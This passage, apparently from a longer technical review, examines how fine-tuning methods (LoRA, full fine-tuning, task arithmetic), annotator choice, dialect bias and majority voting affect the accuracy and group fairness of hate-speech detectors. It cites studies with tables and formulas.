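$$BAx=\sum_{i=1}^{r}(a_i\cdot x)\,b_i$$

Each term measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input and shifts the output in one direction by that amount. With $r=8$, training can add eight of these adjustments to each matrix, and at $r=4{,}096$ the rank no longer restricts the update.

If eight adjustments are too few, training will favour those that lower the average loss most. An adjustment that helps only with coded insults against Mormons lowers it very little, because few comments mention Mormons. Ding and colleagues worried about this because of earlier results on two other techniques that limit what a model can fit. Cuong Tran and colleagues found that pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller, can widen accuracy gaps between groups even when overall accuracy stays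 good. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the same for differentially private training, which adds noise so that nobody can recover individual training examples.

The analogy is limited because a model with fewer adjustable numbers is also less able to memorise a handful of examples, which was how the photograph classifier described earlier failed on blond men. Even pruning doesn't always widen gaps. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a study of speech recognition, removing two layers raised the ratio of Black speakers' word error rate to Asian speakers' from 1.99 to 2.15 in the largest model, but lowered it in the two smaller models.

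LoRA reduced the largest speech model's overall error rate from 21.6% to 17.7% but raised that ratio from 1.99 to 2.20, because it helped the groups with the lowest error rates most. This compares the model before and after LoRA, so it doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have had the same effect.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same comments

Ding and colleagues tested this concern on hate speech by training Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with both low-rank and full fine-tuning. They used four sets of comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset: 13,976 about gender, 11,670 about race, 6,081 about religion and 7,297 about sexuality. They trained on a random 80% of each set, tested on the rest, and repeated this with five random seeds.

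LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar accuracy for every group, including the worst, and a similar gap between the best and worst groups. In most cases, LoRA did not increase the equalised odds difference. Where the methods differed, which one was fairer could depend on the model or the measure. Ding's pilot report, *On Fairness Implications and Evaluations of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, gives the example of Christians in the Mistral tests, for whom LoRA looked less fair than full fine-tuning by demographic parity, fairer by equalised odds and equally fair by accuracy.

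The results for each group appear in charts without tables, so exact rates aren't available. The charts still show that error rates differed across groups with both methods. The axis for the equalised odds difference runs to 35 percentage points for religion and 25 for sexuality.

Several groups were too small to reveal a modest effect. One test set on religion had 514 comments about Muslims and 398 about Christians, but only 68 about Mormons and 57 about Buddhists. If a classifier is right about 85% of the time, its accuracy measured on 57 comments has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points. Averaging over five random splits narrows this somewhat, but equalised odds is calculated separately for hateful and harmless comments, which makes the samples smaller again. Ding and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for unfairness is not evidence of fairness. They did not test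 combinations such as Asian atheists, where the numbers would be smaller still.

They also compared calibration, which is how well a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, they sorted predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averaged the mismatch over all $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Expected calibration error was low and similar for both methods, including in the groups where it was highest. LoRA gave more predictions below 0.1 or above 0.9 than full fine-tuning, a sign of overconfidence. On a platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators, this could mean that moderators review fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

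### Rank had little effect

Ding and colleagues repeated the Llama-2 tests with ranks from 0 to 4,096. At rank 0, training updates only the new classification head, so the classifier is a kind of probe. In the pilot's chart for sexuality, accuracy rose from rank 0 to rank 1, but higher ranks made little difference to accuracy or the gaps between groups. Accuracy for all five groups stayed between roughly 77% and 90%.

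If rank 1 is enough for the task, limiting the rank hardly constrains training, so there is little reason to expect it to hurt performance on small groups. *Mario at EXIST 2025* (2025), a study of sexism detection, also found little benefit from higher ranks, with ranks of 32 and 64 raising F1 by less than 0.3% over rank 16. Learning to write code or solve math problems seems to need more capacity, so results on rank from those tasks may not apply to moderation.

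Group size did not predict accuracy either. This is further evidence against the worry about capacity, but it is weak because the comments also differ in difficulty between groups.

Ding and colleagues did find cases where LoRA was worse on face photographs. When they trained ViT-Base, a small image model, to estimate age, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning on photographs of Black people, the group with the worst results. The difference disappeared with a stronger image model. Tran and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the unfairness from pruning persisted across model sizes.

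These results don't show how fine-tuning changed the models' original errors. Ding and colleagues measured no unadapted baseline for hate speech because their classifiers, like BERT, had a new classification head whose output is meaningless before training. Their closest substitute is rank 0. They could have prompted both models for a verdict before training, as Atwood and colleagues did with PaLM 2.

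### The study that found wider gaps

Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, reporting that low ranks widen the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups. Two of them, Tran and Ferdinando Fioretto, had also worked on the pruning study.

Their classification experiment, however, compared positive and negative texts rather than demographic groups. The task was to judge whether film reviews (the IMDb dataset) and other short texts (SST2) were positive or negative. Das and colleagues created a minority by removing some of the texts in one class from the training data. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the two classes, in percentage points. "50/50" and "25/75" are the paper's names for two levels of imbalance, and it doesn't explain the numbers.

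| Model and data | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IMDb, 50/50 | 14.5 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-2, IMDb, 25/75 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2, SST2, 50/50 | 17.4 | 19.5 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-2, SST2, 25/75 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| OPT 1.3B, IMDb, both levels | 7.2 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| OPT 1.3B, SST2, 50/50 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| OPT 1.3B, SST2, 25/75 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

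For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the gap was 3 to 9 points wider at rank 2 than with full fine-tuning. For Meta's larger OPT 1.3B, rank made almost no difference. The OPT figures for IMDb are identical at both levels of imbalance, which is probably a copying error. Das and colleagues generally trained each model only once, so small differences between ranks may be due to chance.

In a hate-speech classifier, the two classes would be hateful and harmless comments, so the gap that Das and colleagues measured corresponds to

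$$\big|(1-\text{FNR})-(1-\text{FPR})\big|=\big|\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}\big|$$

This measure compares two kinds of error across the whole dataset. It can be large even if the detector treats every target group the same, and zero even if most of the errors affect one group. It also changes with the threshold. If the GPT-2 result carried over to moderation, a low-rank detector would miss more hate when hate was rare in the training data, but it would not necessarily miss more hate against Muslims than against Christians.

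Das and colleagues therefore disagree with Ding and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Both studies included rank 8, so the choice of ranks can't explain the disagreement. But Ding and colleagues used models with 7 billion weights, compared demographic groups and repeated each test with five seeds, while Das and colleagues used smaller models and made one class artificially scarce.

In their other experiment, they collected toxic sentence completions from Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B and fine-tuned the models on harmless replacements. Full fine-tuning removed most of the toxic completions, while low-rank versions kept many of them and stayed closer to the original model's word choices. A prompted detector fine-tuned with a low rank might keep more of its original errors for the same reason, but neither study tested this.

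### Learning rates can look like a rank effect

The two studies also differed in how carefully they tuned training. For each method, Ding searched over several learning rates (which set how far the weights move at each step) and numbers of passes through the data, up to 12 for LoRA and 8 for full fine-tuning. Das and colleagues state a single learning rate for classification and describe no search.

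Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, tested how much the learning rate affects the comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA. They trained a model with 400 million weights to decide whether a user's prompt to a chatbot was safe, using 29,095 labelled prompts and 15 seeds for each method. With conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning had a balanced accuracy of 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. When they chose each method's rate by the same search, full fine-tuning scored 84.1% and LoRA 84.4%, so the original gap came mainly from a poor learning rate for LoRA.

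In that search, the best learning rate for LoRA was ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. If Das and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, they may have undertrained their low-rank models, and some of the apparent effect of rank would then be due to the undertraining.

A small difference in accuracy can also come with a large difference in false alarms. At the conventional rates, the LoRA model was two points less accurate on the main test but flagged 37.9% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 27.1% for full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues did not break errors down by target group, but harmless comments about frequently attacked groups often contain alarming words too, so a badly tuned LoRA detector could plausibly raise more false alarms about them.

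The training target also mattered. On a related model that generates text, training LoRA to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points and closed its gap with full fine-tuning. Training it to write a meaningless sentence of the same length did not help.

Some other parameter-efficient methods may pose more risk than LoRA. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models on ordinary conversations and tested 235 resulting versions with questions that invite stereotyped answers. LoRA and IA3, which rescales activations inside the model, generally disturbed fairness less than methods that train only a set of artificial tokens placed before the input. The tests involved question answering and did not include fully fine-tuned models for comparison. Other researchers have modified LoRA to reduce disparities, as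 in *FairLoRA* (2024) and *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Representation Fine-Tuning*.

### Adding and scaling weight differences

Task arithmetic edits a model by adding the weight changes from separate training runs. If $\theta_0$ is the list of all the original weights and $\theta_g$ the weights after full fine-tuning on comments about group $g$, the difference $\Delta\theta_g=\theta_g-\theta_0$ is called a task vector. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, trained one model for each of $G$ groups and combined the results:

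$$\theta(\lambda)=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Delta\theta_g$$

The developer can change $\lambda$ without further training. The researchers compared this method, called task addition, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at rank 8. They used Llama-2 7B on Measuring Hate Speech, and the much smaller DistilBERT and Qwen2.5-0.5B on Civil Comments. The table gives the equalised odds difference for the worst group, in percentage points. Ranges are 95% intervals.

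| Model and category | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Task addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, gender | 0–18 | 1–9 | 0–9 |
| Llama-2 7B, race | 0–7 | 0–11 | 0–13 |
| DistilBERT, gender | 62–64 | 50–51 | 34 |
| DistilBERT, race | 26–35 | 46–49 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, gender | 6–8 | 23–36 | 13–14 |

The Llama-2 intervals are too wide to rank the methods. With DistilBERT, LoRA had a smaller worst-group gap than full fine-tuning for gender but a larger one for race, although overall accuracy was between 94% and 95% in all four cases. The choice of method can therefore change which groups have more errors, but neither method consistently had the smaller gap. Qwen is a less fair test of LoRA, because LoRA's accuracy was only 77–79%, compared with 88–89% for full fine-tuning, which suggests that the LoRA models were poorly trained.

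Task addition had the smallest gaps on DistilBERT and lowered accuracy by about one point or less. The gaps may be small because the model flagged fewer comments of every kind, which tends to shrink them. Missing more abuse would barely lower accuracy because so few Civil Comments are toxic. The paper doesn't report overall recall, so we can't rule this explanation out. On Qwen, task addition was less accurate than full fine-tuning and less even across groups.

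Changing $\lambda$ shifted the balance between accuracy and fairness. For gender on Llama-2, average accuracy across groups peaked at $\lambda=0.2$, where the average gaps were also relatively large. Above 0.3, the average gaps shrank while average accuracy stayed close to that of the other two methods. The researchers report the worst group's gap only for the $\lambda$ they selected. At that setting, task addition was fairer than full fine-tuning for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups.

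Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why the gaps shrink as $\lambda$ approaches 1. It assumes that a balanced model, the average of the separately trained ones, flags every group at the same rate. The demographic parity difference (DPD) then can't exceed an amount that depends on the distance from that model:

$$\text{DPD}\le 2L\sum_g|\lambda-1|\,\lVert\Delta\theta_g\rVert$$

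Here $L$ limits how fast scores can change as the weights change. The proof has a mistake. Averaging $G$ models adds $1/G$ of each task vector, so the term should be $|\lambda-1/G|$. With seven gender groups, the corrected limit is lowest at $\lambda\approx0.14$, close to where the measured gaps were relatively large, so the theory doesn't explain the results.

The researchers then tried to help specific groups by adding one group's task vector to a fully fine-tuned model. They chose the groups with the largest gaps, which for gender were men and women, the two largest groups in the data. Adding the vector for men reduced the average gaps, but accuracy stayed lower for women than for other groups. Adding the vector for women raised accuracy for trans women but widened the gaps for men. For race, the vector for Asians reduced the average gaps. The vector for Native Americans increased them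 but left accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the harm.

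## How the choice of annotators changes the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning trains a model to match its annotators' labels, including the mistaken ones. If annotators label insults against foreigners as harmless, or Black users' slang as abuse, a model that learns the task perfectly will do the same. The choice of annotators can therefore change which groups' comments a model gets wrong, even when the comments, the model and the training method stay the same.

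### Five sets of labels for the same comments

Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, tested how the choice of annotators changes a fine-tuned model, using GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI. Five groups labelled 494 German-language reader comments from two Swiss newspapers, including some that moderators had hidden or deleted. The groups were 3 trained research assistants, 53 crowd workers from the platform Prolific, 17 from the company Appen, 24 citizen scientists (volunteers from the public) and 107 activists from a women's rights organisation. Within each group, three annotators' votes decided each comment's label.

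Three of the researchers independently labelled every comment to create a gold standard. They agreed on close to 80% and discussed the rest until they reached consensus. They judged 238 comments harmful and 256 harmless. The harmful category includes both hate speech against a group and toxic speech that targets no group. The study counts a label as correct if it matches these three researchers' judgement.

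The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group's labels for the same 100 or 250 comments. The table shows results for 250 comments, calculated from the published counts.

| Source of training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 68% | 95% | 79% | 41% |
| Research assistants | 83% | 84% | 83% | 16% |
| Prolific workers | 82% | 73% | 77% | 15% |
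| Citizen scientists | 75% | 79% | 77% | 25% |
| Activists | 88% | 56% | 68% | 7% |
| Appen workers | 72% | 64% | 68% | 23% |

Only the research assistants' labels raised F1. False alarms fell from 106 to 40, but missed harmful comments rose from 12 to 39. Umansky and colleagues describe this as a gain in precision without a notable loss of recall, which understates the loss, since misses more than tripled. On the harder task of separating hate speech, toxic speech and harmless comments, F1 rose from 65% to 71%.

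Umansky and colleagues conclude from these results that fine-tuning improves on the zero-shot model only if the annotators meet two conditions. Their precision and recall must be similar, or the fine-tuned model will not even match the zero-shot one. They must also recognise hate speech better than the zero-shot model does. The research assistants met both conditions, with an F1 of 84% against the gold standard. The activists failed the first because they had the highest precision of any group and the lowest recall, and the model trained on their labels had the same imbalance.

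The conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. Only one of the five groups beat the zero-shot model, so the second condition is based on a single case. The counts for each model also add up to all 494 comments, so the test included the 250 comments used for training. Each model was trained on those comments five times, enough to memorise some of the labels. Memorisation alone would move each model's score closer to the quality of its annotators' labels.

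### Which prompt counts as "before"

The zero-shot figures in the table come from a prompt that follows the human annotators' instructions, with an added question about which group a comment attacks. For fine-tuning, the researchers used a different prompt, with a choice between hate speech, toxic speech and neither. Umansky and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that, with this second prompt, the untuned model had a precision of 83% but caught fewer than 40% of the harmful comments, for an F1 of 54%.

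Against this baseline, all five sets of labels improved F1, even Appen's. The change in false alarms reverses, because the second prompt alone flagged only 7% of harmless comments. Training on the research assistants' labels doubled that rate instead of cutting it by more than half. A developer who can pick any prompt should compare the fine-tuned model with the best one, as the paper does, but measuring the effect of training requires keeping the prompt the same.

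With a third prompt, which included a short United Nations definition of hate speech, the model flagged 24% of harmless comments. The prompt's wording changed the false positive rate on these real comments by a factor of more than five, though it made little difference in Fasching and Lelkes's test on blunt artificial sentences.

### Misses by target group

The supplement lists how many comments the fine-tuned models missed for each target. The counts here are for models trained on 250 comments, and "nationality" also covers skin colour and origin.

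| Source of training labels | Nationality | Gender | Toxic, no group target | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistants | 14 | 2 | 20 | 39 |
| Prolific workers | 27 | 5 | 29 | 65 |
| Citizen scientists | 13 | 0 | 32 | 51 |
| Activists | 32 | 9 | 51 | 105 |
| Appen workers | 53 | 7 | 19 | 85 |

The model trained on Appen's labels missed fewer harmful comments overall than the one trained on the activists' labels, but it missed many more about nationality. Changing the annotators can move errors from one target to another, and the annotators' interests don't reliably predict which targets will have more errors. The activists came from a women's rights organisation, yet the model trained on their labels missed the most hate about gender. That result is based on only nine comments, which are too few for a firm conclusion.

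The breakdown leaves out the zero-shot model, false alarms and the number of comments about each target, so it does not show how fine-tuning changed any group's error rate. No fine-tuned model missed any hate about sexuality or disability, but the sample may have contained very little of it.

### Dialect in the training labels

Annotators can also misjudge a comment because of how its author writes. Many African Americans, though not all, use a dialect called African American English, as do some other people. Some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary or friendly in this dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined the labels on the Davidson and Founta tweets, the two collections on which Röttger and colleagues later trained BERT. They inferred dialect with a statistical model of word use. The more a tweet resembled African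 American English, the more likely crowd workers were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the Davidson tweets) or abusive (about 0.35 in the Founta tweets).

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: non-offensive tweets flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
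| Founta: non-abusive tweets flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Founta: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

On the Davidson tweets, the classifier flagged harmless dialect tweets five times as often as other harmless tweets, but its overall accuracy was higher on dialect tweets. This is possible only if at least 87% of the dialect tweets in the test were labeled "offensive". Comparing accuracy across author groups would therefore not have revealed the higher false positive rate. The false positive rates may also be too low, because they are calculated as if every label were correct. When annotators wrongly labeled a harmless dialect tweet offensive and the classifier flagged it too, its prediction counted as correct.

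Inferring race from dialect is a weak point of such studies, so Sap and colleagues also used tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets gave the "offensive" class an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African American authors and 13.5% for tweets by white authors. The survey participants' tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that neither group's tweets are more offensive on average.

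The five classifiers of Davidson and colleagues also flagged African American English more often, and they used a much simpler method, logistic regression on words and short phrases. Their training data came from the Davidson and Founta tweets and three other collections, by Zeerak Waseem, by Waseem and Dirk Hovy, and by Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues. The table shows how often each classifier put tweets in a negative class, depending on whether the user's language was closer to that of black or white neighbourhoods.

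| Training tweets | Who labelled them | Class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | crowd workers | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Founta | crowd workers | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Waseem | feminist and anti-racism activists | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy | the researchers | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Golbeck | the researchers | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

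Models trained on crowd workers' labels had the widest gaps, but gaps remained with labels from activists and researchers. The datasets also differ in their tweets and definitions, so the differences in gap size can't be attributed to the annotators alone. The gaps are in how often the models flagged tweets; false alarm rates couldn't be calculated because the test tweets were unlabelled. Some of the gap could reflect vocabulary. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same slur, the gap shrank in most cases but persisted.

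Better labels might not be enough either. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model can learn and amplify a link between dialect and abuse even from perfect annotations.

### Telling annotators about dialect

Sap and colleagues also tried to change the labels by changing what annotators were told. They gave crowd workers a sample of 1,351 tweets in three versions of the task. With no extra information, workers judged tweets in African American English offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the task stated the dialect and to 30.1% when it asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Workers were also less likely to be offended themselves when asked to consider race (18.0% against 26.9% with no extra information), but stating the dialect had no statistically significant effect on whether they were offended.

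This doesn't prove that the new labels were more accurate. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given the answers that seemed least prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, cautions that such cues can also feed annotators' biases. Sap and colleagues also didn't train a classifier on the new labels to see whether the gap in false alarms narrowed.

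### Newer models and dialect

The old labels still cause false alarms in newer classifiers. In the thesis *Language, Identity, and Bias*, Dees (2025) fine-tuned DistilBERT on the Davidson tweets, ran it on 1.1 million tweets in African American English and hand-labelled about 500 from each predicted class. Of the sampled tweets that the model classified as hateful, 22% were hateful, 44% were merely offensive and 34% were harmless. Variants of the n-word appeared in 38% of the false predictions. Dees had no matching sample of white-aligned tweets and so could not compare false alarm rates between dialects.

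Prompting a general-purpose model to label the data may not remove the dialect gap, even though nobody has trained the model on the crowd workers' labels. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven datasets, then trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in Standard American English, and had a higher false positive rate for them. Adding dialect information to the prompt increased the rate of flagging, whereas Sap and colleagues had found that giving people this information reduced it. Developers who replace crowd workers with a language model may therefore lose this way of reducing the gap.

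In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested prompted models more directly by having Llama-3-8B rewrite 3,000 posts in five dialects and counting how often four models changed their verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo changed 8.5% of its verdicts for the African American version and 10.5% for the British one, so African American English did not stand out in the total number of changes. However, the models were more likely to change a verdict from harmless to "hateful" when the post was in African American or Jamaican dialect than in the other three. For the two strongest models, most harmless verdicts stayed the same in every dialect.

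These figures are hard to interpret because the rewriting changed the content of some texts, which may have changed some of the verdicts. In one published example, the rewrite adds two clauses and several comic-book spellings to a plain sentence about a medical procedure. About 2.5% of the rewrites were refusals.

Annotators also influence prompted models. Developers often train these models to follow instructions using reward models, which learn from human preferences how to score answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American texts than on mainstream English ones, and often scored the African American version lower. Safety training doesn't necessarily fix such biases. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026)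 tested for racial stereotypes and found that bias remained pronounced after safety fine-tuning when the prompt named the dialect. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion detection, GPT-4o-mini missed joy about four times as often in African American English. These tasks are not hate detection, but a model that mistakes joy for anger could plausibly mistake harmless posts for abuse too.

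### Reclaimed slurs before and after moderation training

None of these studies measured one model's dialect gap before and after fine-tuning it to detect hate. The closest evidence is about reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur had labelled each post, assuming that its author also belonged to that community. These annotators judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed.

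Moderation training had no consistent effect. In the two comparisons between a moderation model and the general-purpose model behind it, ShieldGemma recognised reclaimed slurs better than Gemma 2, while Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 had F1 scores within 0.01 of each other. Another moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every post with a reclaimed slur. The comparison is loose because the general-purpose models had to label slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, while most of the moderation models classified posts for harm and the researchers converted the results into the same two labels.

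Almost all systems did worst on the n-word, where their agreement with the annotators was at or below chance level. Adding a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy to permit reclaimed language raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. But it did so by lowering the scores of both reclaimed and derogatory posts, by 0.13 and 0.06 on average, so the model would also miss more real abuse. These posts are hard to classify because their meaning often depends on who wrote them, and a model or an annotator may not be able to tell that from the text.

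### Annotators' beliefs and the majority vote

Annotators also differ in ways that training or instructions may not change. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later study led by Sap, compared toxicity ratings with the raters' identities and beliefs. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, raters with more racist beliefs tended to leave anti-Black language unmarked and to mark African American English as toxic. A model trained on their labels would tend to miss more abuse of Black people and wrongly flag more text by Black authors. Stereotypes can also affect labels. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), novice annotators were more sensitive to hate against groups they saw as competent, and disagreed less about it.

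Correcting for strict and lenient annotators solves only part of this problem. The Rasch model behind the Measuring Hate Speech dataset gives each annotator a single severity value, which can adjust for someone who is lenient about everything but not for someone who is lenient only about abuse of one group.

A majority vote can make the problem worse. Suppose a share $q$ of a large pool of annotators would call a comment hateful. If three of them vote, the chance that the final label is "hateful" is

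$$P(\text{majority says hateful})=3q^2(1-q)+q^3=3q^2-2q^3$$

If only a quarter of the annotator pool recognises a coded insult, perhaps because it targets them, the comment gets the label "hateful" 16% of the time. The vote therefore reduces that minority's influence on the model by more than a third.

The alternative is to train on every annotator's label. For one comment, the average loss is then

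$$-\big[\,q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $q$ is now the share of the comment's own annotators who called it hateful. The loss is lowest at $p=q$, so the model learns to predict the share of people who would object, not the winning side. With a threshold of 0.5, it would still leave the coded insult alone. But a score of 0.25 gives a platform something to act on, for example by sending the comment to a human moderator. Developers can also train a separate output for each group of annotators, which forces them to decide openly whose judgement should count for which comments.

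*Annotators with Attitudes* recommends looking beyond single aggregated labels, and the posts that Chance and Chang used come with every annotator's answer. Umansky and colleagues suspect that, in the Swiss study, activists with a high threshold for hate speech dominated the majority votes and left some hateful comments unmarked. If so, majority voting caused part of the activists' low recall. Training GPT-4o-mini on the activists' individual labels would have tested this, but the researchers used only the majority labels.

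## Groups and datasets absent from the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data includes only the comments that annotators were given to label, but a detector in use also has to judge comments from other websites, in other languages and about groups that rarely appear in that data. Fine-tuning may not help with these comments, and it could make the model worse at judging them than it was with a prompt alone.

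A dataset absent from the fine-tuning data brings a new source, new annotators and often a new definition of hate, but seldom a new target group, because the other training data usually cover the same groups. To test a model on an unseen group, researchers must remove every text about that group from the training data. Developers often can't tell which groups are missing, because many datasets don't record targets.

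### HIPPO with one dataset left out

The cleanest test on unseen datasets is in *From Specialization to Generalization*, which keeps the model and the prompt the same. The researchers combined 36 English datasets into about 650,000 training examples and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 4 billion weights. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory, and named the result HIPPO. For each of nine test datasets, they also trained a version without that dataset.

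The table gives the scores on the 15 classification tasks. Most are macro F1 scores.

| Dataset | Question | Zero-shot | Trained without this dataset | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18 | misogynous? | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| EDOS | sexist? | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| HASOC19 | hateful or offensive? | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| HatEval19 | hateful to women or immigrants? | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
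| OffensEval20 | offensive? | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| HASOC19 | targeted? | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| HatEval19 | targeted? (two subtasks) | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |
| OffensEval20 | targeted? | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| AMI18 | details of the misogyny | 41.6 | 42.1 | 73.4 |
| EDOS | type of sexism | 37.9 | 43.4 | 71.2 |
| EDOS | finer type of sexism | 20.2 | 27.6 | 51.8 |
| HASOC19 | type of offence | 31.2 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
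| HateXplain | hateful, offensive or normal? | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.5 |
| Jigsaw | types of toxicity | 59.2 | 70.1 | 80.7 |
| OffensEval20 | type of target | 43.0 | 69.8 | 70.3 |

On the first five tasks, which test whether a model can tell if a text is harmful, the average rose from 67.4 with the prompt to 73.2 after training on other datasets, and to 78.2 after training on everything. Just over half of the gain therefore came from other teams' data. Training on other datasets helped little with the subtypes in AMI18 and EDOS, which are specific to each dataset, and most of the improvement on them required training on the dataset itself.

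The zero-shot model beat the version trained without the dataset on six of the 17 tasks: the questions about harm in HASOC19 and HatEval19, the three questions about targeting, and ParaDetox, which asks for a polite rewrite of a toxic text. It also beat the fully trained model on three of those six: HatEval19's question about hate and the targeting questions in HASOC19 and OffensEval20.

HatEval19's training tweets seem to prepare a model poorly for its test tweets. A model trained on them alone scored 55.7, below the zero-shot score, while a prompted GPT-5-mini reached 66.8. To explain the results on the targeting questions, the researchers suggest that the datasets have incompatible proportions of targeted texts. About half of HatEval19's training texts are targeted, compared with 85% in HASOC19 and 88% in OffensEval20. This can't be the whole explanation, because full training included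 each dataset's own proportions and the model still scored below zero-shot on two of them. Lopsided data may be part of the problem. If HASOC19's test set has the same proportions as its training set, a model that called every text targeted would score about 46, close to the 44.0 of the model that wasn't trained on HASOC19.

Prompting might outperform fine-tuning more often with better prompts. The researchers didn't optimise their prompts and left out definitions and annotation guidelines. Umansky and colleagues' results suggest these can matter a great deal.

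After full training on English-only data, HIPPO also did worse than the zero-shot model at classifying texts in other languages and on translated versions of HateCheck, with the weakest results in Arabic and Hindi. It handled harmless sentences almost perfectly but often missed slurs, so it mainly erred by missing hate. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset matched the zero-shot model on classification and generally beat it on HateCheck. Too much English training seems to have caused the drop in performance, rather than fine-tuning itself.

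HIPPO's results don't cover unseen groups. When the researchers withheld AMI18, a misogyny dataset, they still trained the model on EDOS and HatEval19, which contain plenty of hostility towards women.

### Trained on one dataset, tested on four others

Most developers have far fewer than 36 training datasets. *xList-Hate* tests detectors trained on just one. The researchers trained separate models on Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab) and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They then tested each model on the other two datasets, as well as on HateCheck and a small collection called ETHOS.

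They also tested a checklist, in which a prompted model answers ten simpler questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur, calls for exclusion or only quotes someone else's hate. A decision tree, a small set of learned if-then rules, turns the ten answers into a verdict. Only the tree learns from labelled data, so changing the training dataset can't alter how the language model answers the questions.

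The table gives AUC for two models. The zero-shot column is the average over the same four unseen datasets as the columns beside it.

| Model and training data | Own dataset, fine-tuned | Own dataset, checklist | Other four, fine-tuned | Other four, checklist | Other four, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B, HateXplain | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
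| Gemma 3 12B, Stormfront | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 24B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 24B, HateXplain | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 24B, Stormfront | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

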